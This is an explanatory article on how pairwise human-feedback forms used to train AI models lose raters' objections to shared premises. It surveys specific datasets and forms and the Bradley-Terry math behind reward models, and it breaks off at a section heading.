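# Recording objections to an AI system's premises in human feedback data

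## What is premise-level rejection?

Premise-level rejection is an objection to something an answer takes for granted. A person who objects in this way would still reject the answer no matter how well it was rewritten from the same premise. This matters for AI assistants because developers train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. People usually judge by choosing the better of two answers, and someone who thinks both rest on wrong premises cannot record that objection by choosing one.

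A premise here is anything taken for granted in an answer, a question or a rating task. Raters are the people whose judgments developers record. Some are paid annotators, and others are ordinary chatbot users.

### How ratings train a model

An AI assistant begins as a language model that can only continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw model, gave George W. Bush and then went on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, answered in two sentences and stopped. That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example questions with good answers until it replies to questions instead of continuing them.

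Human feedback comes next. Suppose a resident asks the assistant, "What should our town do about Main Street?"

1. The resident's question is the prompt. The model writes two candidate answers to it, A and B.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one.
3. The developer stores the choice as preference data. In the format that *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) sets out, a record holds the prompt, the two answers and a single 0 or 1 for the rater's preference.
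4. From many such records the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score standing in for human approval. (The standard formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer.)
5. The assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

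Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the stored pairs. An objection that was never recorded in those pairs is therefore missing from this training too.

Developers ask for comparisons partly because raters' scores are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and partly to save money, since people need to judge far fewer answers once the reward model exists. But the reward model can't learn anything the rater's choice didn't express, and it then scores answers that no rater has seen.

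Human feedback is now only part of this later training. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. No program can check what a town should do about a street, so the training signal for that kind of question has to come from a person's judgment or a model's imitation of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes human feedback as "partial observations" of what people value, and a rejected premise is one of the things those observations can leave out.

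### Two raters on Main Street

Answer A recommends retiming the traffic signals and adding a turning lane. Answer B takes three rambling paragraphs to recommend a parking ban, which would make room for a second lane each way. Both assume that the aim is to move cars faster, without arguing for that aim or mentioning that the town might have another.

A commuter who wants to get home sooner rates the pair and picks A because she finds it clearer than B. A shopkeeper rates the same pair. He thinks Main Street should have fewer cars and more room for people on foot, so he would reject both answers, but the form only lets him choose A or B. He picks A because it is short, and his record is identical to the commuter's.

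The commuter's complaint about B is a response-level rejection, an objection to the quality of one answer. The shopkeeper's complaint is a premise-level rejection, because a better answer with the same premise would still not satisfy him. The commuter would be content if a good editor improved B. The shopkeeper would still object if both answers included cost estimates and traffic counts, and a more persuasive plan for speeding up cars might bother him even more.

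A rater can reject every answer on offer and still accept the premise. A taxpayer who also wants faster traffic might reject both A and B because the town can afford neither. She would accept a cheaper plan with the same aim, so her objection is response-level. Some complaints are unclear until someone asks a follow-up question. A rater who writes "Neither answer mentions cyclists" might accept a faster road with a cycle lane beside it, or might think speed is the wrong measure altogether.

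Premises usually come in groups. Someone who assumes that Main Street should carry cars faster probably also assumes that the people who matter are those driving through, and that a two-minute delay is worth spending money to avoid. Together, such premises form a framing, which determines what people take a question to be about and what counts as a good answer.

The shopkeeper can compare two answers even though he rejects what they share. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* quotes a closely parallel example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which people debate whether to vote for Daniels or O'Leary for president, assuming that those two are the candidates. In fact two other people are running. The debate is useless for deciding how to vote, but the false assumption hardly matters if the debaters only wanted to compare the character and ability of Daniels and O'Leary.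 Similarly, the shopkeeper can report quite accurately which answer is clearer, but a developer learns nothing from that report about what he thinks the town should do.

### Why a plain "no" leaves the premise standing

Even if the form let the shopkeeper say no, that might not be enough, because denying a statement can leave its presuppositions in place. In linguistics, a presupposition is what a speaker takes for granted in saying something, as opposed to what the speaker asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which presupposes that somebody stole them. The denial ("It isn't the knave that stole the tarts") and the question ("Is it the knave that stole the tarts?") both presuppose the same thing. Linguists call this survival projection. It is the hallmark of a presupposition, and survival under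 negation is a standard test for one.

Ordinary disagreement works the same way. Potts (2025) uses the example "Sam quit smoking" in *Presupposition*, a handout for a Stanford linguistics course. A listener who replies "No, he didn't" or "I doubt it" still grants that Sam used to smoke. Similarly, suppose answer A includes the sentence "Retiming the signals will fix the traffic problem on Main Street." If the shopkeeper replies "No, it won't," he disputes that retiming the signals will work but still grants that there is a traffic problem. Worse for him, he sounds as if he has a different plan for fixing it.

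Potts connects this to political language, noting, as the linguist George Lakoff does, that negating a frame evokes it. One of his examples is "tax relief". The word "relief" casts somebody as the blameless victim of an affliction, and "congestion relief" does the same for drivers. A resident who speaks against the congestion relief plan partly concedes that congestion is the problem that needs relief.

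A listener has to interrupt to object to a sentence's premise. Yablo uses this to test what a sentence presupposes, adapting the test from von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004), which goes back to a 1976 paper by Benny Shanon. If a sentence presupposes something the listener did not know, the listener can sensibly reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that." If the sentence asserts it, the reply is silly, since the speaker's point was to tell the listener. Yablo's example, "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", presupposes that the speaker has a guru and asserts that the speaker is going to the airport. A listener can answer "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru", but hardly "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport."

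By this test, the aim in answer A is a premise and the retiming is the claim. It would be strange to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know the town should retime its signals," because the answer's purpose was to give that advice, but it would be natural to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, who decided that Main Street is for getting cars through?"

The fit is not exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates presuppositions that come from particular words, as "the traffic problem" presupposes that there is one, from conversational presuppositions, which don't. The aim of moving cars faster is mostly of the conversational kind. Readers infer it from "retime the signals" because retiming makes sense as an answer only if the town wants faster traffic, not because the phrase itself encodes that aim. Yablo warns that the "wait a minute" test applies mainly to presuppositions fixed by meaning, and that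 it gives at best a sufficient condition. An interruption that sounds natural is good evidence of a premise, but a premise may be present even when the interruption sounds odd.

Some ways of saying no do reject a premise. Cohen, in *How to Deny a Presupposition*, discusses a writer who remarks that God either won't solve his problems, "because he has chosen to remain uninvolved", or can't, "because he doesn't exist". Only the second version denies the presupposition that there is a God. Cohen finds that people who want to reject a presupposition typically choose such stronger wording over a bare negation. Yablo reports a case from P. F. Strawson in which a seller claims that the lodger next door has offered twice the price, but there is no lodger. The buyer can properly answer "That's false" and give the missing lodger as his reason. In both cases, the reason shows which premise is being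 rejected. The shopkeeper could do the same with "No, because the street shouldn't be for cars in the first place", but he would need somewhere to write his reason.

If nobody objects to a premise, the conversation tends to treat it as agreed. Linguists call this accommodation. Von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, describes how listeners make this adjustment "quietly and without fuss", so that a speaker can mention taking her daughter to the doctor without first saying that she has a daughter. He says listeners may go along because they have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or because they don't care enough about the point to disrupt a smooth conversation. He adds that they should go along only where the premise is uncontroversial, and that a contested claim should be stated openly so people can argue about it. The aim of a town's main street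 is plainly contested, and an assistant that builds the aim into its advice treats it as agreed without that discussion.

Unlike the purpose of a street, the daughter's existence is a matter of fact. Von Fintel quotes a closer example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. Eight people at a conference want dinner and have no plan. One of them picks a restaurant and sends someone for cabs, and because nobody objects, she becomes the leader. Somebody could have asked who she thought she was, deciding for everyone. The shopkeeper's objection is of the same kind, and it is harder to raise on a rating form than on the pavement.

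All of this evidence is about conversation, and none of it comes from studies of people rating an AI system's answers. Linguists built these tests largely from invented sentences and judgments of which replies sound odd. Their work explains how an objection to a premise can get lost even when a person openly disagrees, but it doesn't measure how many raters have such an objection. A click on "A is better" is also a weaker signal than the denials linguists analyse, because it rejects B in favour of A without denying A.

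### Where a rejected premise can sit

The Main Street premise comes from the system's answers. The resident asked an open question, and A and B introduced the aim of moving cars faster. This is the central case, and the one that training can most directly change, because the same model could have started from a different premise or asked the resident what the street is for.

A premise can also be in the user's question. Potts gives an extreme example, "Why did you murder Prof. Jones?", which no suspect can answer directly without confessing. A milder example is a resident asking, "How can we get cars through Main Street faster?" Here the aim is the resident's own, and an answer about signal timing does what the resident asked. The shopkeeper may dislike the aim as much as before, but he disagrees with the resident, so a low rating would wrongly blame the assistant. Even the open question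 presupposes that the town should do something about Main Street, and a rater who would leave the street alone rejects that premise.

The rating task has premises too. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the usual procedure, in which raters see two outputs and say which one is better. This assumes that one is better in some sense that matters. The assumption holds for the commuter, but it holds for the shopkeeper only if "better" means "easier to read", and by picking A he appears to accept a comparison that he thinks is beside the point. Retraining the assistant would not remove this premise, because it is part of the rating form, which the form's designers can change.

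## Which feedback forms let people reject a premise?

The form in the Main Street example offers only A or B, but many real forms have more options. Some have a button for rejecting both answers, others let a rater rewrite one, and for a while raters at OpenAI could discard the question. But none of the research forms below has a separate label for a rejected premise. A rater like the shopkeeper would have to use an option that also covers gibberish, factual errors or indecision, and in several projects the developers left those records out of training.

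### A flag on the question

OpenAI tried a way of rejecting questions and then gave it up. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each took around ten minutes, because raters did much more than pick a winner:

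1. They read the question and flagged it if it made no sense or should not be answered. A flag ended the task there.
2. They read the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked each claim for support and relevance.
3. They did the same for the second answer.
4. They compared the two on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence.
5. They gave a final rating for overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with "Equally good" in the middle.

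For most of the project, raters had to give only the final rating in nine tasks out of ten. Towards the end, the team removed the question flags because it "felt that they were being overused". Nakano and colleagues give no count or examples of the flags, so it is unclear what overuse meant. Raters may have been skipping tedious tasks, although hourly pay removed one obvious reason to do so, or they may have found more bad questions than the researchers did. The public dataset contains the 19,578 comparisons that the team considered suitable for training a reward model, about 2,000 fewer than it collected, but no evidence links that gap to the flags.

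The flag in WebGPT's main form covered several complaints at once, including that a question "should not be answered". A separate group of raters, who compared WebGPT's answers with popular Reddit answers, had a similar checkbox labelled "This question does not make sense". Their instructions told them to use it sparingly, for cases such as a question whose meaning was entirely unclear or one that nobody could understand without opening a link. That excludes a clear question with a false premise. The main form's "should not be answered" could cover such a question. For example, one of the team's test questions was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" A rater might flag it, or might prefer to keep it and reward an answer that corrects the premise.

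The shopkeeper could not have used the flag at all, because the premise he rejects came in with the answers.

Very little of what raters entered reached the reward model. The team trained it only on the final rating, merged "much better" with "better", and treated a tie as an even chance for either answer. They also tried adding an auxiliary loss, which trained the model to predict some of the other ratings as well as the winner. This did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons, although learning why raters liked an answer might help a model predict which one they chose. Doubling the number of comparisons did raise accuracy, by about 1.8%, so a team with limited rater hours had some reason to collect more comparisons rather than more detailed ratings.

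This failure is only weak evidence against collecting richer feedback. The team tested whether extra ratings help predict the final choice. The shopkeeper picks A for being short whether or not he can also object, so a form could record his objection perfectly and still fail that test. Nakano and colleagues called the idea a promising direction for further work.

The team reports that the finished WebGPT model "usually accepts the implicit assumptions made by questions", although its browsing commands included one for abandoning a question as nonsense or controversial. In a small experiment, they asked it about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in sceptical, neutral and affirming wordings. The affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often. But the models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the wording had no clear effect on this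 pattern. Keeping the flag might not have changed these results, since a flagged question produced no rating for the reward model to learn from.

The team also found a premise that the model introduced. They collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The answer with the highest reward-model score included a warning that there is no typical wedding, but the warning was only about American weddings. A rater who objected to this American premise would have had nothing to flag, because the question itself is fine.

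### Buttons that reject both answers

Chatbot Arena is a public website for ranking AI models. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one model, the other model, "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who rejects a premise that both answers share can choose "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

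Visitors write their own questions, which removes one source of confusion. A person who votes "both are bad" is unlikely to be objecting to a premise in the question, since it is their own. But the vote still covers everything that can be wrong with two answers, from an invented fact to a mistaken aim. Chiang and colleagues describe "tie" and "both are bad" as buttons for people who are unsure, and the shopkeeper isn't unsure. He has a definite view that the button can register only as dislike. (DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow had a similar mark for answers that were all of low quality.)

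The site is meant to rank models against each other, which also limits what a rejection can do. The ranking method treats each vote as a number between 0 and 1 for which model won. Chiang and colleagues work mainly with win-or-lose votes and note that the method extends to ties, but no number on that scale means that both models failed.

Some developers ask for a reason as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 samples that NVIDIA released for training reward models. Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. They could choose from six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could also choose "Neither response is valid". They had to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words of English.

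On this form the shopkeeper could finally reject the premise by picking the seventh option and writing, "Both answers assume the street is for cars." Other raters may interpret the option differently, because "valid" could mean that an answer is accurate, is relevant or makes sense. The prompts also came from strangers' conversations with chatbots, so a rater might choose "neither" because of something in the prompt.

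But Wang and colleagues removed every sample in which even one person chose "neither". They took the rule from NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of 9,125 samples. Their description of the filter doesn't include the number of samples removed, and readers can't work it out from the published total, which covers only the samples that remained.

Suppose five people judge the Main Street answers. Four prefer A, and the shopkeeper chooses "neither". His one vote removes the whole sample from the training data, including the four votes for A, which is more power than he has on most forms. But the reward model learns nothing from the sample about what he wanted instead, and what it has learned elsewhere about streets and traffic doesn't change.

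He might do better to vote for A and object in the justification. His sample might then be kept, with his written reason attached. The preference score would still misrepresent his view, because Wang and colleagues calculated it by averaging the numerical grades, which his explanation wouldn't change.

A later filter could also remove disputes over framing. For each sample, the team kept the three grades closest to one another and dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart. They reasoned that such a gap meant the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. This is sensible if the aim is a consistent dataset, but people who disagree about what a street is for may well grade the same answers far apart, and the filter can't distinguish their disagreement from careless reading.

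### Ties that hide a rejection

Anthropic's 2022 feedback form had no button for rejecting both replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, using a row of buttons that ran from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The detailed instructions told workers to press a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad, "and especially if both have serious problems", and added that this would help to avoid teaching the AI bad behaviour.

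The advice worked because Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference. A worker who disliked both replies could therefore keep either from counting as a win by choosing one of the middle buttons. But the same buttons also served for two excellent replies, so the rule removed those votes too.

The team did want its model to challenge some premises. It suggested that workers try nonsense requests such as "Why is it important to include machine screws when cooking pasta?", hoping the model would learn to reply that nobody should put screws in pasta. This handles a bad question better than a flag does, because a worker can reward the reply that objects. But it works only if at least one of the two replies objects. If both explain the benefits of machine screws, the worker again has no better option than the middle buttons.

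*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 30 models in ten Indian languages, also used one tie option for several different judgments. Hired workers compared two answers on a smartphone and chose the first, the second or "Both are equal". The guidelines told them to choose "equal" only if necessary, when they couldn't analyse the answers or when both were "blunders or garbage". If both answers were good, they were to pick the better one. So "equal" mostly meant that both answers were useless or that the worker couldn't tell which was better. The team took the majority of three votes on each pair and recorded a tie if all three differed, so the tie category also included split opinions.

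Some of the project's questions had premises that a local person might dispute. One, written for Kannada speakers, asked why film actors don't become prominent in politics in Karnataka as they do in neighbouring states. A worker who thought film actors do become prominent there could not say so with the buttons. Workers also had to record 20 to 35 seconds of speech explaining their choice, and they could have objected to the premise there. But the guidelines told them to explain why they had picked one answer and rejected the other, and not to add facts of their own. Watts and colleagues used the votes to rank models, not to train them.

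CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) discouraged ties even more firmly in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, telling raters that the tie option "should be used very, very rarely", for answers that were indistinguishable or equally poor. Developers have a practical reason to discourage ties, since a tie gives them little information about which answer a model should imitate. But the instruction puts extra pressure on someone in the shopkeeper's position to choose A.

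Similar pressure may come from the companies that manage raters. In the NVIDIA dataset, raters from Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while those from another company, Translated, more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly. They add that the two groups worked on different prompts, which could also explain the gap.

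### Rewriting or marking an answer

A rater who can edit an answer doesn't need a label for what is wrong with it. In the last phase of Anthropic's project, Bai and colleagues let the workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork edit one of the two replies. When a worker did this, the team stored the edited version as better than the original and dropped the comparison between the two model replies. The shopkeeper could have replaced the turning lane in answer A with wider pavements. The training data would then have contained an answer with his premise ranked above one with the commuter's, which none of the other forms could have achieved.

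The team estimates that edits affected less than 10% of the about 22,000 comparisons from that phase. An edited pair doesn't show why the worker made the change. Correcting a date and changing the purpose of a street produce the same kind of record, so someone would have to compare the two texts to tell them apart. Editing also takes effort, and a person can object to a plan without having a better one ready.

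An edit can record an objection to a premise only if the editor is allowed to change that premise. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), a related dataset of feedback and edits, one person writes feedback on an answer and another edits the answer to follow it. An edit counts as bad if it includes changes that the editor thinks are necessary but the feedback didn't ask for. This rule keeps edits faithful to the feedback, which is the skill the project wanted a model to learn, but it also means that an editor who notices a bad premise has to leave it alone unless the first person flagged it.

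CH-Wang and colleagues gave their raters an easier task than editing. The raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. The reasons for disliking a passage included "It's too one-sided and misses other perspectives" and "I just disagree with it", and raters could write anything else in a box. These options come closer to recording a rejected premise than anything on the other forms, though a rater could tick "I just disagree with it" to dispute either a claim about signal timing or the aim behind it. Raters took 455 seconds to complete the whole form for a pair of answers, only 9% longer than choosing a winner alone.

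A premise often isn't stated in any passage that a rater could mark. Answer A never says that Main Street exists to move cars, so the shopkeeper could highlight only the recommendations that follow from that idea. After marking passages, raters could also raise broader objections by ticking or writing reasons for disliking an answer as a whole. But a language model then rewrote each answer to fix the disliked passages one at a time, and the only feedback that CH-Wang and colleagues list as input to that rewrite is the comments on passages. The team then trained on the resulting before-and-after pairs. A rewritten answer A might therefore recommend a better turning lane while still assuming that Main Street exists to move cars.

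The study covered questions about a supplied document, such as a restaurant review or a news article. CH-Wang and colleagues expect that advice or tutoring would need a different list of reasons.

### The thumbs-down in consumer chatbots

Ordinary users usually judge a single answer, so they can reject it without choosing another. If the shopkeeper asked a chatbot about Main Street and got answer A, he could press the thumbs-down button, but he would have difficulty explaining why.

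According to OpenAI's help page on reporting content, a ChatGPT user taps the thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", and can choose "Safety or Legal concern" before following further prompts. Gemini users who mark a response as bad can select a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and type additional feedback, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. For Claude, *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a tutorial by the outside company Guideflow, shows a menu for the type of issue and a text field headed "What was unsatisfying about this response".

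The choices these guides name are about safety or law, and a plan for faster traffic is neither unsafe nor illegal in the usual sense. The guides don't list every choice, so a menu may have one that fits better. The text fields for Gemini and Claude are more promising, since a user can type "You assumed the street is for cars" without needing a matching category.

Tracing what happens to such a comment afterwards is harder. On a page for business customers, who have to opt in before sharing feedback, OpenAI says it uses the feedback to find patterns of use, measure quality and inform future evaluation and training. That could mean somebody reads the shopkeeper's sentence and acts on it, or that a system counts only his thumbs-down.

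### The forms compared

| Form | How a person can reject | What else the option covers | What happened to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues: question flag | Flag a question that makes no sense or should not be answered | Unclear or unsuitable questions | The flag ended the task, and the team later removed it |
| Chiang and colleagues: "both are bad" | Reject both answers | Any fault the two answers have | The site collects votes to rank models |
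| Wang and colleagues: "Neither response is valid" | Reject both answers and write a reason | Errors, irrelevance, problems with the prompt | One such vote removed the whole sample |
| Bai and colleagues: middle buttons | Express almost no preference | Two equally good replies | The team left out the weakest preferences |
| Bai and colleagues: edit option | Rewrite one reply | Any improvement, large or small | The team stored the edit as better than the original |
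| *HelpSteer3*: feedback and edits | Write feedback for an editor to follow | Any suggested improvement | Edits that departed from the feedback counted as bad |
| Watts and colleagues: "Both are equal" | Choose it and record a spoken reason | Useless answers, or a worker who can't judge | The majority of three votes went into a ranking |
| CH-Wang and colleagues: marked passages | Highlight text and tick "I just disagree with it" | Disputed claims as well as premises | A model rewrote disliked passages to make training pairs |
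| CH-Wang and colleagues: tie | Choose it in very rare cases | Indistinguishable answers | The passage rewrites did not use it |
| ChatGPT, as OpenAI describes it | Thumbs-down, then select an issue | Any dissatisfaction | The instructions end when the user submits |
| Gemini, as Google describes it | Mark as bad, with an optional reason and text | Any dissatisfaction | The instructions end when the user submits |
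| Claude, as Guideflow describes it | Thumbs-down, then an issue type and text | Any dissatisfaction | The tutorial covers only how to fill in the form |

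## Why can't a choice between two answers show an objection to both?

An objection to something both answers share lowers both scores equally, so it cancels out when the training formula subtracts one score from the other. Losing the objection does limited harm to training by itself. Training suffers more when raters never see an answer built on another premise, because the reward model's scores for such answers are then guesses.

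### The formula keeps only the difference

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the Bradley-Terry model like this, where r(A) is answer A's score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives a shorter form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Adding the same amount c to both scores doesn't change the probability, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B).

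Suppose the commuter would score answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, since she finds both useful and A clearer. The shopkeeper would score them at −1 and −2, since he wants neither and finds A less tiresome to read. The difference is 1 in both cases, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so each of them would pick A about 73% of the time. A developer couldn't tell them apart even from many such votes. A finer scale wouldn't help, because "A is much better" only indicates a larger difference.

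*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that every answer has a fixed true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the rater picks the answer with the larger total. The formula results if the difference between the two biases follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution. The shopkeeper's dislike of faster traffic adds a bias of −3 to both A and B, so it cancels out of that difference, leaving only his taste for short answers.

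Collecting more votes on the same kind of pair doesn't reveal the objection. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the reward model's scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only up to an added constant.

### When the missing level matters

A choice between two answers doesn't record whether either one is any good. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of an answer's quality.

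The absolute level of a score matters whenever a system has to decide whether to answer. Suppose the town puts its assistant on a public website and wants it to pass difficult questions to a human planner. The assistant could write 32 answers and show the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. But that answer might only be the least bad of 32 plans for speeding up cars, and a reward model trained on pairs has no fixed score below which an answer counts as unacceptable.

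Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured this problem in a test based on the sentiment of film reviews. The number of unacceptable answers that best-of-N let through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting raters reject every candidate, which gives the scores a meaningful zero. Their test covered answers below a quality threshold, not rejected premises.

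### Why a missing answer does more damage in training

Training an assistant is different from deciding whether to show an answer, because training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare with one another. Rafailov and colleagues give the best policy (the ideal pattern of answers for a given set of scores) as

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the model would have written that answer before this stage of training. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c to the score of every answer multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the factors cancel and the best policy stays the same. This holds even if c differs from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier teams shifted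 their scores to average zero for every prompt, which would make little sense if the average score mattered here.

The proof doesn't show that the shopkeeper's objection is harmless to lose, because it requires a constant that applies to *every* possible answer. His objection counts against A and B, but not against a plan with a different aim, such as a third answer, C, that recommends wider pavements and slower traffic.

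| Answer | Commuter's score | Shopkeeper's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: retime the signals and add a turning lane | 2 | −1 |
| B: ban parking to make room for second lanes | 1 | −2 |
| C: widen the pavements and slow the traffic | −1 | 2 |

If the form offered A and C, the commuter would pick A about 95% of the time and the shopkeeper would pick C about 95% of the time. The shopkeeper's objection looks like a constant only because the form he filled in didn't include C.

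Suppose that before this training the model writes A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, and that β is 1. The best policy would write C about 0.15% of the time if trained to the commuter's scores, and about 37% of the time if trained to the shopkeeper's. The difference comes from C's score relative to A's, which the developer never collected. Votes between A and B fit both policies equally well.

This second loss comes from gaps in coverage. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) explains that preference data usually cover only some of the possible prompts and answers, and do not directly constrain the reward model's predictions for the rest. Training then makes this worse by steering the assistant towards whatever the reward model overvalues. For example, if the reward model scores C too low, the assistant may stop writing C, and then no later rater will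 see it and correct the mistake.

Researchers often build this limit into their theory. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), for instance, assumes that a learned reward model is close to the true one only on answers that the original model would typically write. This is partly why the policy formula keeps the assistant close to the original model. Rafailov and colleagues say this keeps it near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the assistant near its original framing, so even with the shopkeeper's scores, an answer that starts at 2% needs a large advantage in score to become common.

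Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's leanings survive and can shape the reward model's guess about C. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

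To test this, they trained pairs of reward models on identical data with identical settings, varying the base model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset reduced the gap substantially, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The study tested one-word answers, which are very different from advice about a street, so it doesn't measure how reward models score unfamiliar premises. It does show that two developers could collect identical votes and end up with reward models that have different values where those votes give little guidance.

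### Do candidate answers share a framing?

The coverage problem is serious only if real candidate answers tend to share premises. Developers commonly generate candidates by asking the same model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The best evidence on what this method leaves out comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Community Alignment dataset.

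The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared three answers to each. One answer was balanced and the other two took opposite sides of a known difference in values. The main analysis used two such differences from the World Values Survey. One contrasts "secular-rational" values (reason and social change) with "traditional" values (religion and tradition). The other contrasts "self-expression" values (personal autonomy) with "survival" values (economic and physical security).

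About 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each saw 20 of the prompts. They chose among the three prepared answers and an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Separately, 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers expressed.

People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The main analysis excluded cases where people picked the ordinary Llama answer, which may exaggerate the mismatch. But people's choices don't affect the finding that, on average, only 15% of sets of four answers drawn from one model in the usual way included any that expressed traditional values, and 30% included any that expressed survival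 values. Raising the randomness did not reliably help, because a model's wording can vary a lot without changing the values it expresses.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the first group can't express their preference by voting.

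Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. They did this by asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

The team then tested whether more varied candidates changed what models could learn. They took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset, and had GPT-4o choose the candidate that best fitted a given value. When all the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, fine-tuned models beat their original versions about as often as expected by chance. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. These results show that the choice of candidates can determine whether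 a model can learn a preference, but not that people would notice the change, because the same GPT-4o judge picked the training answers and scored the results.

This is fairly close to the Main Street case, since an answer that takes faith for granted differs from a secular one in its premises, not just its polish. But the study covers only two broad differences in values, and the dispute over Main Street may not follow either. Respondents also had to pick one of the four answers, so the study can't show how many would have rejected them all.

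Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also found similarity across models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models each write 50 answers to 100 open-ended questions, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how close those lists were. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave the identical motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself," for a self-help page.

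Those figures are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that answers to the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. But neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison, and people might converge just as much. For example, most of the models compared time to a river when writing a metaphor about it, as people have done since antiquity.

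The similarity measure can also miss differences in premises. Answers A and C both discuss lanes, pavements and traffic on one street, so they could score as very similar even though they are based on different premises about what the street is for. The similarity figures are therefore only weak evidence for the coverage argument, which rests mainly on Zhang and colleagues' study.

### Mistaking what the rater could have chosen

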